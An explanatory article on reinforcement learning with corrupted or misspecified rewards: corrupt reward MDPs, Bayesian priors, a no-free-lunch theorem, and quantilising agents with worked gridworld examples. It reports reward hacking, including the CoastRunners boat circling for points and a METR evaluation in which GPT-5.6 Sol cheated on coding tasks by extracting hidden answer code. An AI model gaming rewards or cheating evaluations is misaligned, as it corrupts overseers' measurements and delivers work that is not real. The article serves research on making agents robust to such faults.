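# Priors over reward functions for reinforcement learning under misspecification

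## The true reward, the observed reward and what a prior adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. It may come from a game's score, a sensor, a human rater or another program, and it stands in for something the designers want, such as a clean floor or a won race. Some actions can increase the reward without achieving what the designers want, and the agent learns to take those actions too.

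Designers can prepare for this by making an assumption about how the signal relates to their intention. They might assume, for example, that the signal is wrong in only a few places, or that whoever wrote it was competent. Statisticians call an assumption made before seeing the data a prior. A prior over reward functions specifies which rewards the designers might mean, how likely each one is, and what signal the agent would probably see under each.

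### A gridworld with three cells

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

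A robot starts in cell 2 of a row of three cells, numbered 1 to 3. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, and receives the reward of the cell where the step ends. The reward is 3 in cell 1, 2 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 3. The run lasts ten steps.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its return is the sum of the rewards it collects. Going left and staying there has a return of 30, staying in cell 2 has a return of 20, and going right and staying there has a return of 10. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment, so these three policies have regrets of 0, 10 and 20. When chance plays a part, return and regret are averages over the possible runs.

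*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that standard methods can compute the best policy directly when the transition function and rewards are known and there are few enough states. Usually, though, the agent has to learn about its environment by acting in it.

### A second reward function

Now suppose that the reward sensor in cell 3 has stuck at 9.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
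|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, R | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Observed reward, R-hat | 3 | 2 | 9 |

An agent that takes the readings at face value expects 90 from going right and 30 from going left. It goes right, earns 10 in true reward and has a regret of 20. It cannot calculate that regret from its own records, because they contain only R-hat.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally defines this situation as a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP). A CRMDP is an ordinary MDP with the true reward R as its reward function, plus a corruption function that takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent observes there, R-hat. In the gridworld, the corruption function leaves the rewards in cells 1 and 2 unchanged and turns any reward in cell 3 into 9. A state is corrupt if R and R-hat differ there. One can equally well define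 a CRMDP by giving R and R-hat side by side, as in the table.

The definition covers errors from any source. Everitt and colleagues apply it to a badly written reward, to an agent that hijacks its own reward channel, and to a household robot that finds its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. In all these cases, the error may not average out over repeated visits. A sensor with ordinary noise reads sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, so enough visits give a good estimate, but the stuck sensor in cell 3 will still read 9 on the hundredth visit.

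OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known real case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The point of the game, as most people understand it, is to finish the course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. In CRMDP terms, R-hat is high around the loop, while R, which depends on finishing, is zero there.

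In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

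The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its normal practice, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Here the automatic score is the observed reward, R-hat, and solving the task within its rules is the true reward, R. Even the lowest estimate depends on how many of the cheats the evaluators caught. METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which served as a prior.

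### Three kinds of misspecification

Writers on this subject use "misspecification" for at least three faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the boat race the reward signal itself is wrong. Researchers can reproduce this on a very small scale. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on a proxy reward, a reward written or learned as a stand-in for the true one, found two distinct ways to game it unaided. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that the proxy for large language models comes from human annotations, labels by other AI systems or programs that check answers. In that survey, a proxy is misspecified only when it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. The CRMDP definition is stricter. If every observed reward in the gridworld were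 exactly double the true reward, every cell would be corrupt, even though the best policy would be the same.

A different fault arises when the signal is sound but the agent's list of possible true rewards does not contain the right one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns what a person wants from demonstrations and from pushes on the arm. In one scenario, the person wants cups carried close to the table, but the robot's model of human preferences has no term for distance to the table. Carefully tracking uncertainty does not help here, because the robot only works out which of its hypotheses fits best, not whether any of them fits well. Bobu and colleagues therefore had the robot also estimate how well its best hypotheses explained the person's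 input, and treat a poor fit by all of them as a warning. They concede that a wrong hypothesis can sometimes explain the input fairly well, in which case the robot mistakes the gap in its hypotheses for slight noise in the person's behavior.

The remaining fault occurs when a reward is used in an environment it wasn't designed for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The reward works on that terrain. Then the robot meets lava, which the engineer never considered, and its terrain classifier produces an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight in. The lava could be described as a corrupt state like any other, but an agent that knows which terrain the engineer had in mind also knows where the reward was never meant to apply, which is information the agent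 with the stuck sensor lacks.

### Support, weights and Bayes' rule

A prior is a probability distribution over pairs of reward functions, one true and one observed. Its support is the set of pairs it does not rule out, and its weights are the probabilities of those pairs.

Bayes' rule turns the prior and the readings into a new set of beliefs, the posterior:

P(R | R-hat) = P(R-hat | R) × P(R) / P(R-hat)

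P(R) is the probability, before any readings, that R is the true reward function. P(R-hat | R), the likelihood, is the probability of these readings if R were the true reward function, and it depends on the assumptions about errors. The denominator sums the numerator over all candidates, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the readings in cells 1 and 2 are known to be accurate, the sensor in cell 3 reads 9, and the true reward there is either 1 or 9. Suppose also that one sensor in twenty is stuck at 9 and the others are accurate. If one cell in ten has a true reward of 9, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for a true reward of 9 and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for a true reward of 1. The posterior probability that the true reward is 9 is therefore 0.1/0.145, or about 69 percent. The expected true reward in cell 3 is about 6.5 per step, more than the 3 in cell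 1, so the robot should go right. If only one cell in a hundred has a true reward of 9, the same reading gives a probability of 17 percent and an expected reward of about 2.3, so the robot should go left. Returning to cell 3 for another reading would not change these probabilities, because a stuck sensor and an accurate one would both repeat the 9.

Later evidence may still correct weights that are somewhat off, but it can't bring back a possibility outside the prior's support, because that possibility has probability zero and zero times anything is zero. If the designers give stuck sensors a probability of zero, the robot becomes certain that cell 3's true reward is 9, and stays certain whatever it observes later. The robot arm that had no term for distance to the table had the same problem. Cromwell's rule is statisticians' advice to avoid such zero probabilities.

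Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the likelihood. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the true reward R as a random variable, because the agent does not know it, and assumes that, given R, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the proxy depend on the training environment the designer had in mind. In their model, a proxy is more likely if it leads to behaviour with higher true reward in that environment.

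### Hard assumptions as priors

Many results on corrupt rewards use no explicit probabilities and instead assume, for example, that at most two states are corrupt. Such an assumption partly specifies a prior, since it fixes the support but not the probabilities within it.

If ten states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible true reward functions. If the agent has a reading from every state and at most two readings are wrong, it can keep all ten (one way), reverse one (ten ways) or reverse two (45 ways), which leaves 56 functions in the support. Everitt and colleagues give a smaller case, with two states that have readings of 0 and 1 and at most one corrupt state. The assumption then rules out only one of the four candidates, in which the true rewards are 1 and 0. How far a hard assumption narrows the candidates depends on how many states there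 are compared with the number that may be corrupt.

One way to choose a policy is to put weights on the CRMDPs in the allowed class and maximise the average across them. The Bayesian agents that Everitt and colleagues analyse do this, with a positive weight on every CRMDP in the class. The other way is to use no weights and judge a policy by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it would have in any member of the class. This guarantee is attractive because nobody has to defend a set of probabilities, but it no longer applies if the true CRMDP is outside the class. Plausible classes can exclude it. For example, one might assume that R and R-hat never differ by more than some small amount. Everitt and colleagues considered and rejected this assumption because the boat race and the shower both violate it, as the observed reward there is high and the true reward may be zero.

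### Distance between states

A prior can also restrict the shape of the true reward. This requires a distance between states, which is a number d(s, s') for each pair of states. It is zero only between a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through another state is never shorter than the direct way. The Lipschitz condition is the rule that the rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them:

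|R(s) − R(s')| ≤ d(s, s')

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, impose this condition on the true reward and let the observed reward break it. They point out that doubling all the rewards requires doubling the distances too.

In the three-cell gridworld, let the distance be the number of steps between cells. The true rewards 3, 2 and 1 satisfy the condition, since neighbours differ by 1 and the two end cells by 2. The readings 3, 2 and 9 violate it, because cells 2 and 3 are one step apart but their readings differ by 7, and cells 1 and 3 are two steps apart but differ by 6. At least one reading must therefore be corrupt, but the condition alone does not determine which. The reading in cell 3 may be wrong, or the true reward there may be 9 and the readings in cells 1 and 2 may both be far too low.

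If we also assume that at most one cell is corrupt, it must be cell 3, because only cell 3 takes part in both violations. Its true reward must be within 1 of cell 2's and within 2 of cell 1's, so it is between 1 and 3. Cell 1's reward is 3, so the robot can go left with zero regret, although it never learns cell 3's true reward.

### The assumptions researchers have proposed

Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can learn the true reward when every kind of corruption is possible, so in practice designers must choose which assumptions to make. Everitt and colleagues assume that few states are corrupt and that the designers may know some uncorrupted ones. Mancuso and colleagues assume that true rewards vary smoothly across states, while errors appear as isolated spikes. Work on corruption budgets, including *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), lets errors occur anywhere but limits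 their total size to C. Another approach assumes that errors occur randomly at known rates, so the agent can correct for them on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a sensible designer, whose proxy produces good behaviour in the environment she wrote it for.

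## What observed rewards alone cannot settle

If a reward signal can be wrong in any way at all, its readings are no evidence about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues proved a precise version of this, the CRMDP No Free Lunch theorem, which they compare to similar results on optimisation. It covers rewards that take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and a class of CRMDPs that contains every true reward function and every corruption function. For every policy, starting state and number of steps:

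worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

Even the best agent can therefore do no more than halve the worst-case regret of a policy that someone designed to fail.

### Every world has a mirror

The proof matches each CRMDP in the class, or "world" for short, with a mirror world. There, every state's true reward is 1 minus its original value. The mirror's corruption function first subtracts the true reward from 1, which restores the original value, and then makes the same error as before. In symbols, let K(s, x) be the reading in state s when the true reward is x. The mirror has R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and K⁻(s, x) = K(s, 1 − x), so

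K⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = K(s, R(s)) = R-hat(s)

Both worlds produce the same readings, and both are in the class because the class contains all such functions.

An agent can only act on what it observes, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. At each step it earns R in one and 1 − R in the other, so its two returns over t steps add up to t. Let G be its return in the original world, M the highest return any policy could get there and m the lowest. The agent's regret in the original world is M − G. The best policy in the mirror world is the one that did worst in the original, and its return there is t − m. The agent gets t − G, so its regret in the mirror world is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world, applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest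 completes the proof.

The three-cell gridworld illustrates this. In the original world, the true rewards are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the sensor is accurate. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the sensor reports 1 minus the true reward. The robot therefore observes 1, 0.5 and 0 in both worlds. Over ten steps, going left has a regret of 0 in the original world and 10 in the mirror world, going right has a regret of 10 and 0 respectively, and staying in the middle has a regret of 5 in both.

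One half is only a lower bound, and the worst-case regret can be higher. Suppose the sensor reads 0 everywhere and exactly one of the three cells, each equally likely, has a true reward of 1. Every policy then collects 10/3 on average, while a robot that knew the right cell would collect 10. Every policy therefore has a regret of at least 20/3 (about 6.7) in at least one of the three worlds, compared with the theorem's lower bound of 5.

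Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to their household robot. The high reward reading it gets for standing in the shower may be false. Baking cakes instead may not help, because the reading for cakes may be the false one and the shower reading may be accurate.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turns the proof into a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point each round. A scorekeeper reports the results accurately for four rounds, and then the reports flip. The player can't tell from further play whether the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. One verified record, showing the real result of a later round next to the scorekeeper's report, settles the question, but only because under the rules a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. In the class that Everitt and colleagues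 consider, errors can differ from state to state, so one such record would settle the question for only one state.

Nik Khah gave this record to several language models and asked each for a one-letter verdict, with no written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B recognised a lying scorekeeper every time. But when nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report, it called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38 percent of cases. It made no mistakes on the same histories when the prompt stated the answer. The model is old by 2026 standards and had no room to reason, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a particular agent may fail to reach the right answer even when the evidence logically settles the question.

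### Fewer worlds, or simpler ones

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that two candidate reward functions are enough to create this problem, so it does not depend on admitting absurd worlds. Turner measures a policy's proportional regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible return as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Doubling all the rewards does not change this measure. If the agent cannot learn about the true reward, and the candidates include a reward function R and a reversed version of it, −mR + b with m positive, then every policy has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half, unless all policies earn the same return.

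Another response is to keep all the candidates but give simpler ones more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann examine this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), for an agent that infers what a person wants from what the person does. Behaviour depends on the person's reward function and on their "planner", the more or less rational process that turns the reward function into actions. A planner that maximises R produces the same behaviour as one that minimises −R. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these two explanations are about equally complex, and that some degenerate explanations, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, are simpler than the sensible one. They concede that complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and that a contrived language could make the right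 explanation the shortest.

The same reasoning applies to mirror worlds, since describing one takes only the original description plus two instructions to subtract from 1. A prior could still favour the original world for some other reason. But the readings are equally likely in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the ratio of the two worlds' probabilities.

### Limited corruption and easy environments

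Everitt and colleagues then add two assumptions. Under limited reward corruption, the designers specify a set of safe states, where the observed reward is always right, and a maximum number q of the other states, called risky, that can be corrupt. The safe states might be those in which the agent is back in the laboratory that built it. A small q excludes most mirror worlds, because if the readings in a world are accurate, its mirror has a wrong reading in every state whose true reward isn't exactly one half.

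The other assumption is that the environment is easy, which has three parts:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so there are no traps.
- In every state it has an action that keeps it there.
- For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for instance, are worth 1/2 or more.

The condition on rewards excludes needle-in-a-haystack problems, in which only one reachable state has a nonzero true reward and corruption makes its observed reward 0 too. Everitt and colleagues admit that real tasks seldom let an agent go anywhere and stay there. They assume the agent can do so because this strengthens a negative result, since traps and scarce rewards cannot be the reason an agent fails in such an easy environment.

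### Six states and two errors

They test two Bayesian agents, neither of which rules out any world in the class. The "RL agent" maximises expected observed reward. The "CR agent" maximises expected true reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence, so it avoids a state with a high observed reward if it concludes that the reward is probably false.

Their Theorem 16 shows that it need not. For any number n of risky states and any q from 2 to n, some class of worlds meets both assumptions, yet both agents' worst-case regret per step in that class approaches 1 − 1/n as the run gets longer. Rewards in that class run from 1/n to 1, so no policy could do worse. The theorem does not show that this happens in every class that meets the assumptions.

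In an example with six risky states and q = 2, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. It visits all six risky states and gets readings of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. At least two worlds fit these readings.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward, R-hat | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| R in the accurate world | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
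| R in the swapped world | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The swapped world has two corrupt states, as q allows, and the same six true rewards in a different order, so it is just as easy. Under most priors that treat errors as rare, the CR agent judges state 6 best and settles there. In the swapped world it then earns 1/6 per step instead of the 1 available in state 1, a regret of 5/6 per step. The time it spent exploring doesn't affect this regret in the long run, and the agent never discovers its mistake because the observed reward in state 6 stays at 1.

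A different prior might change which state the agent prefers, but the worst-case regret is 5/6 whichever single state that is. If the agent prefers state 5, the class contains a world with the same readings in which state 5 is worth 1/6 and state 1 is worth 1. The same is true for states 2, 3 and 4. If the prior gives so little weight to high readings that the agent prefers state 1, the worst case is the world in which the readings are accurate.

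The proof for the CR agent needs one condition on the prior, which Everitt and colleagues explain in a footnote. In at least one world in the class, once the agent has visited every state, some state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Almost all priors meet this condition (they have measure 1 in the space of priors), but some highly uniform ones may not. The proof for the RL agent doesn't need this condition, because they restrict that agent's class to worlds where exactly one state has an observed reward of 1, and the agent always goes to that state.

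### What the prior rules out and how it weighs the rest

The example suggests that a worst-case guarantee depends on which worlds a prior rules out, not on how it weighs the rest. Reducing q from 2 to 1 tests this well because it changes only the prior's support. The condition on rewards requires at least one of the six states to be worth 1. If the reading in state 6 were wrong, the other five readings would have to be right, and none of them is 1. So state 6 must be worth 1, and an agent that knows this can settle there with no further regret, whatever weights it gives to the remaining worlds. Ruling out a second error reduces the worst-case regret from 5/6 to 0, which no change of weights could do for an agent that settles on one preferred state.

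However, weights can matter in a smaller class. If the accurate and swapped worlds are the only two possibilities, an agent that gives the accurate world a probability of 99 percent chooses state 6 and has a worst-case regret of 5/6. An agent that gives each world 50 percent chooses state 5, which is worth 5/6 in both worlds, over states 1 and 6, which each have an expected reward of 7/12. Its worst-case regret is 1/6. The equal weights help because state 5 is certain to be good, whereas no state is certain to be good in the full class with q = 2.

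Even in the full class, an agent can guarantee a regret below 5/6 by ignoring the readings and visiting the six states in turn. Under the easy-environment assumption, the true rewards in ascending order must be at least 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, so their average is at least 7/12. The agent's regret is therefore at most 5/12 per step in every world, half that of the Bayesian agent with a favourite state. Quantilisation, which picks at random among states with high readings, develops this idea.

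The support thus sets the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, but an agent may choose a policy that does much worse. For example, an agent with one of the highly uniform priors that the footnote exempts is indifferent between several states, so by its own estimate it loses nothing by dividing its time among them. But it need not do so, and if it always chooses the same state, its worst-case regret is 5/6 again.

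Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) prove in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that, for a finite set of environments and a finite number of steps, the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve equals the average regret of the best policy under the worst prior. The worst prior is the one that makes the best policy's average regret as high as possible. In their setting, the agent knows the rewards but not the transitions, but the argument should also hold for a finite class of CRMDPs, because average regret is still a weighted sum over worlds. The prior in the gridworld above, under which the one good cell is equally likely to be in any of three locations, is of this unfavourable kind.

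Finding the worst prior does not by itself give the agent a safe policy. Every fixed prior has an optimal deterministic policy, but Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this policy is only a best response to that prior and doesn't solve the worst-case problem. In their experiments, policies computed for the worst case were more robust than those computed for a uniform prior.

### Worst case and average

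One objection to Theorem 16 is that worst-case regret is a harsh standard, because it counts the swapped world in full however rare such worlds are. Suppose again that only the accurate and swapped worlds are possible, and that the swapped one has probability p. An agent that stays in state 6 then has an average regret of 5p/6 per step, or about 0.008 when p is 1 percent. With accurate weights, the policy with the highest expected true reward has the lowest average regret by definition, and Theorem 16 does not contradict this. Average regret may well be what designers care about if they deploy thousands of robots and can tolerate a few failures, but the case for using it is weaker where a single failure would be intolerable.

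Worst-case regret also leaves out people's ability to step in. Turner considers a supervisor who can replace the agent's policy with the best one after t steps. If the agent can then always return to its starting state within k steps, its worst-case proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, the bound is about 14 percent. The bound assumes that the supervisor knows the true reward and that the agent doesn't resist. If the first move is irreversible, the worst case can still be a complete loss, even for the move that keeps more options open, so Turner sets worst-case regret aside.

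The reply depends on the weights being accurate, and the readings cannot correct them. If the swapped world occurs 30 percent of the time but the agent assigns it a probability of 1 percent, the agent stays in state 6 and has an average regret of 0.25 per step. With the right weights, it would choose state 5 and its average regret would be 0.17. The difference never shrinks, because the two worlds always give the same readings. Economists call this partial identification. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that data can narrow the possibilities to an "identified set" but give no information about where in that set the truth lies.

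Even where data could correct the weights, an agent may never collect that data. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe options that yield an average reward of 1/2 and risky ones that may yield 3/4. The agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and choosing the best option under that hypothesis. If its prior gives almost no probability to good risky options, it will probably never try a risky option, and its regret per round stays above a fixed amount however long it plays.

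Designers who don't trust a single set of weights can use several. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes this approach, robust Bayesian analysis, which allows many distributions within each identified set. Suppose they can say only that p is between 1 and 30 percent. Staying in state 6 then has an average regret of up to 0.25 per step, while staying in state 5 has 0.17 whatever p is, so a cautious designer would choose state 5. If inspections of similar sensors showed that p was below 20 percent, state 6 would be better.

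## Assuming that few states are corrupt

An agent that knows only that at most q states are corrupt can't tell which readings to distrust, but it can avoid relying on any single one. Visiting every state in turn, as in the six-state example, avoids that reliance but ignores the readings altogether. A quantilising agent discards states with low readings and then picks at random among the rest.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea for use in software whose stated goal omits something its operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt rewards.

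### The quantilising agent

Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the designers choose a threshold δ below 1. The agent then takes four steps:

1. It wanders at random until it has visited every state at least once, and records the readings.
2. It lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. It picks one state from the list, with equal probability for each.
4. It goes to that state and stays there.

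The household robot, for example, would look for many ways to get a high reading and then choose one at random. If the shower is the only place with an inflated reading, the robot will probably choose something else. If the readings are also noisy, the agent can revisit each state until its averages are precise enough, and the guarantee below stays the same.

### The regret bound

The guarantee needs the easy-environment conditions on movement and rewards. Suppose the designers know of no safe states, so all |S| states are at risk.

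Let L be the number of states on the list. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth 0. The others are worth at least δ, because their readings are right. The agent can therefore expect at least δ(1 − q/L) per step, and no policy can earn more than 1, so

regret per step ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/L)

The condition on rewards means that at least (1 − δ)|S| states are worth δ or more, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that L is at least (1 − δ)|S|. Strictly, the condition concerns true rewards, and an error could keep a good state off the list by lowering its reading. The final bound still holds, because each error that hides a good state leaves one fewer to make a bad state look good. Writing f for the corrupt share q/|S|,

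regret per step ≤ 1 − δ(1 − f/(1 − δ))

A higher threshold guarantees more reward from the honest states, but it also shortens the list, so the corrupt states may make up more of it. The best compromise is where the derivative of δ − δf/(1 − δ) is zero, which gives (1 − δ)² = f, or δ = 1 − √f. Substituting this value gives Theorem 23:

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Corrupt share of states | Best threshold δ | Bound on regret per step |
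|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% (1 in 25) | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If one state in 25 is corrupt, the list has at least five states, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent therefore has at least an 80% chance of picking a state whose true reward is at least 0.8, so its expected reward is at least 0.64 per step. If two states in 2,000 are corrupt, the bound on regret is 0.06, whereas Theorem 16 gives classes of the same size in which the Bayesian agents' regret is almost 1.

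This is an average over the agent's random choice. In the 25-state case, one run in five may end in the corrupt state, where the agent stays for good. An agent that drew again from the list every few thousand steps would have nearly the same average regret with much less variation between runs.

The bound is useful only when corruption is rare. Under the same condition on rewards, an agent that picks a state at random, ignoring the readings, earns at least 1/2 on average. Theorem 23 guarantees less than that once more than about 8.6 percent of states may be corrupt. This is partly because the proof counts each uncorrupted state on the list as worth only δ, but the agent can also do worse than a random choice. In the six-state example with q = 2, the recommended threshold is 0.42, which puts four states on the list. In the swapped world, those states are worth 3/6, 4/6, 5/6 and 1/6, so the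 average regret is 11/24, slightly more than the 5/12 from visiting all the states in turn.

### Choosing q and the threshold

Designers will rarely know q exactly, and underestimating it weakens the bound more than overestimating it does. Suppose they assume that 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and set δ to 0.97, when the real share is 1 percent. The bound rises to 0.34, although the right threshold would have given 0.19. If the real share is about 3.2 percent, the guarantee disappears. If they instead assume 1 percent and the real share is 0.1 percent, the bound is 0.11 rather than 0.06. Designers who are unsure should therefore choose a q on the high side.

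They may also be tempted to raise the threshold because the agent then seems to do better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that quantilisation has a dial that appears to improve performance while increasing risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. The formula shows how this could happen. With one state in 25 corrupt, the average reading on the list keeps rising as δ goes from 0.8 to 0.96, but the bound on regret rises too, from 0.36 at 0.8 to 0.46 at 0.9 and 0.81 at 0.95. At 0.96 there is no guarantee.

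### Why ordinary randomness does not help

A random choice can improve the worst case. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few with an unlucky order. Shuffling the list first ensures that no particular order is reliably slow. In the boat race and the shower, the errors lie in the states a reward-maximising agent would choose, and a random choice breaks that link. If errors fell on states at random, the agent would gain nothing by randomising.

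Many standard agents act at random some of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability it picks an action at random. A softmax agent can take any action, but is more likely to take those it rates higher. Example 24 in the paper by Everitt and colleagues shows why neither offers the same protection.

The example has an honest state with a reward slightly less than 1, say 0.9, and a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Only one action leads to the honest state, and all the others lead to the corrupt one. With ten actions, an epsilon-greedy agent that acts at random 10 percent of the time is in the honest state on only 1 percent of its steps. A softmax agent is there at most 10 percent of the time, because it rates each of the other nine actions higher. Adding more actions makes both agents worse. A quantilising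 agent with δ = 1/2 picks each state with probability 1/2, so its regret is 0.45 per step. The epsilon-greedy agent's regret is about 0.89, and the softmax agent's is at least 0.81.

The quantilising agent does better here because it randomises over states, however many actions lead to each. But its protection depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If they described the corrupt state as nine separate states with the same reading, the quantilising agent would also go wrong nine times in ten. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, similarly worries that a very capable system could generate thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action. Another commenter replies that the system should sample from a model of what trusted people do, which would make a variation common only if those people often chose it. This reply relies on a different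 assumption from a limit on the number of corrupt states.

### When the agent cannot stay in one state

Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by staying in one state. Picking at random among high-reward policies instead of states is a poor substitute, because most of those policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state if there are many ways to enter and leave it. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to get their rewards from different states.

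Their general agent works in environments where every fixed policy settles into a long-run share of time in each state, called its occupancy measure, regardless of where it starts. A state's contribution to a policy is its share of time multiplied by its observed reward. A set of k states is "δ-value supporting" for a policy if each state in the set contributes at least δ/k. Suppose a policy loops through four states with observed rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, spending a quarter of its time in each. The two states with reward 1 contribute 1/4 each, so together they support the policy at δ = 1/2.

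The agent estimates these contributions for every policy. It then chooses non-overlapping supporting sets that cover as many states as possible, draws one of the covered states at random, and follows the policy supported by that state's set. Policies with large supporting sets are more likely to be chosen, which is sensible because it takes many errors to spoil them. Theorem 28 gives the same bound as before, 1 − δ(1 − q/L), where L is now the number of covered states.

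This bound is often weak. If every policy spends nine steps travelling for each step in a rewarding state, no set can support a policy at a δ above 0.1, so the bound cannot fall below 0.9. Computing the bound is also feasible only for tiny problems. A grid of 25 tiles with five actions has 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, policies that always take the same action on the same tile. Choosing the best non-overlapping sets is a form of the set-packing problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Everitt and colleagues say the definition is for theoretical purposes only and leave a practical approximation to future research.

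### The 2017 gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple quantilising agent on a grid of 25 tiles, where it could move in four directions or stay put. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the agent with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. One version was epsilon-greedy, with 10 percent random actions, and the other used softmax. Each agent had 100 runs of a million cycles. The table gives the average true reward for each agent, and its last row gives the average expected from choosing uniformly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

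| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Uniform draw (predicted) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 in every layout but earned almost no true reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent earned far more true reward and came close to the prediction. Its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, as expected of an agent that settles on either a goal tile or the corrupt one.

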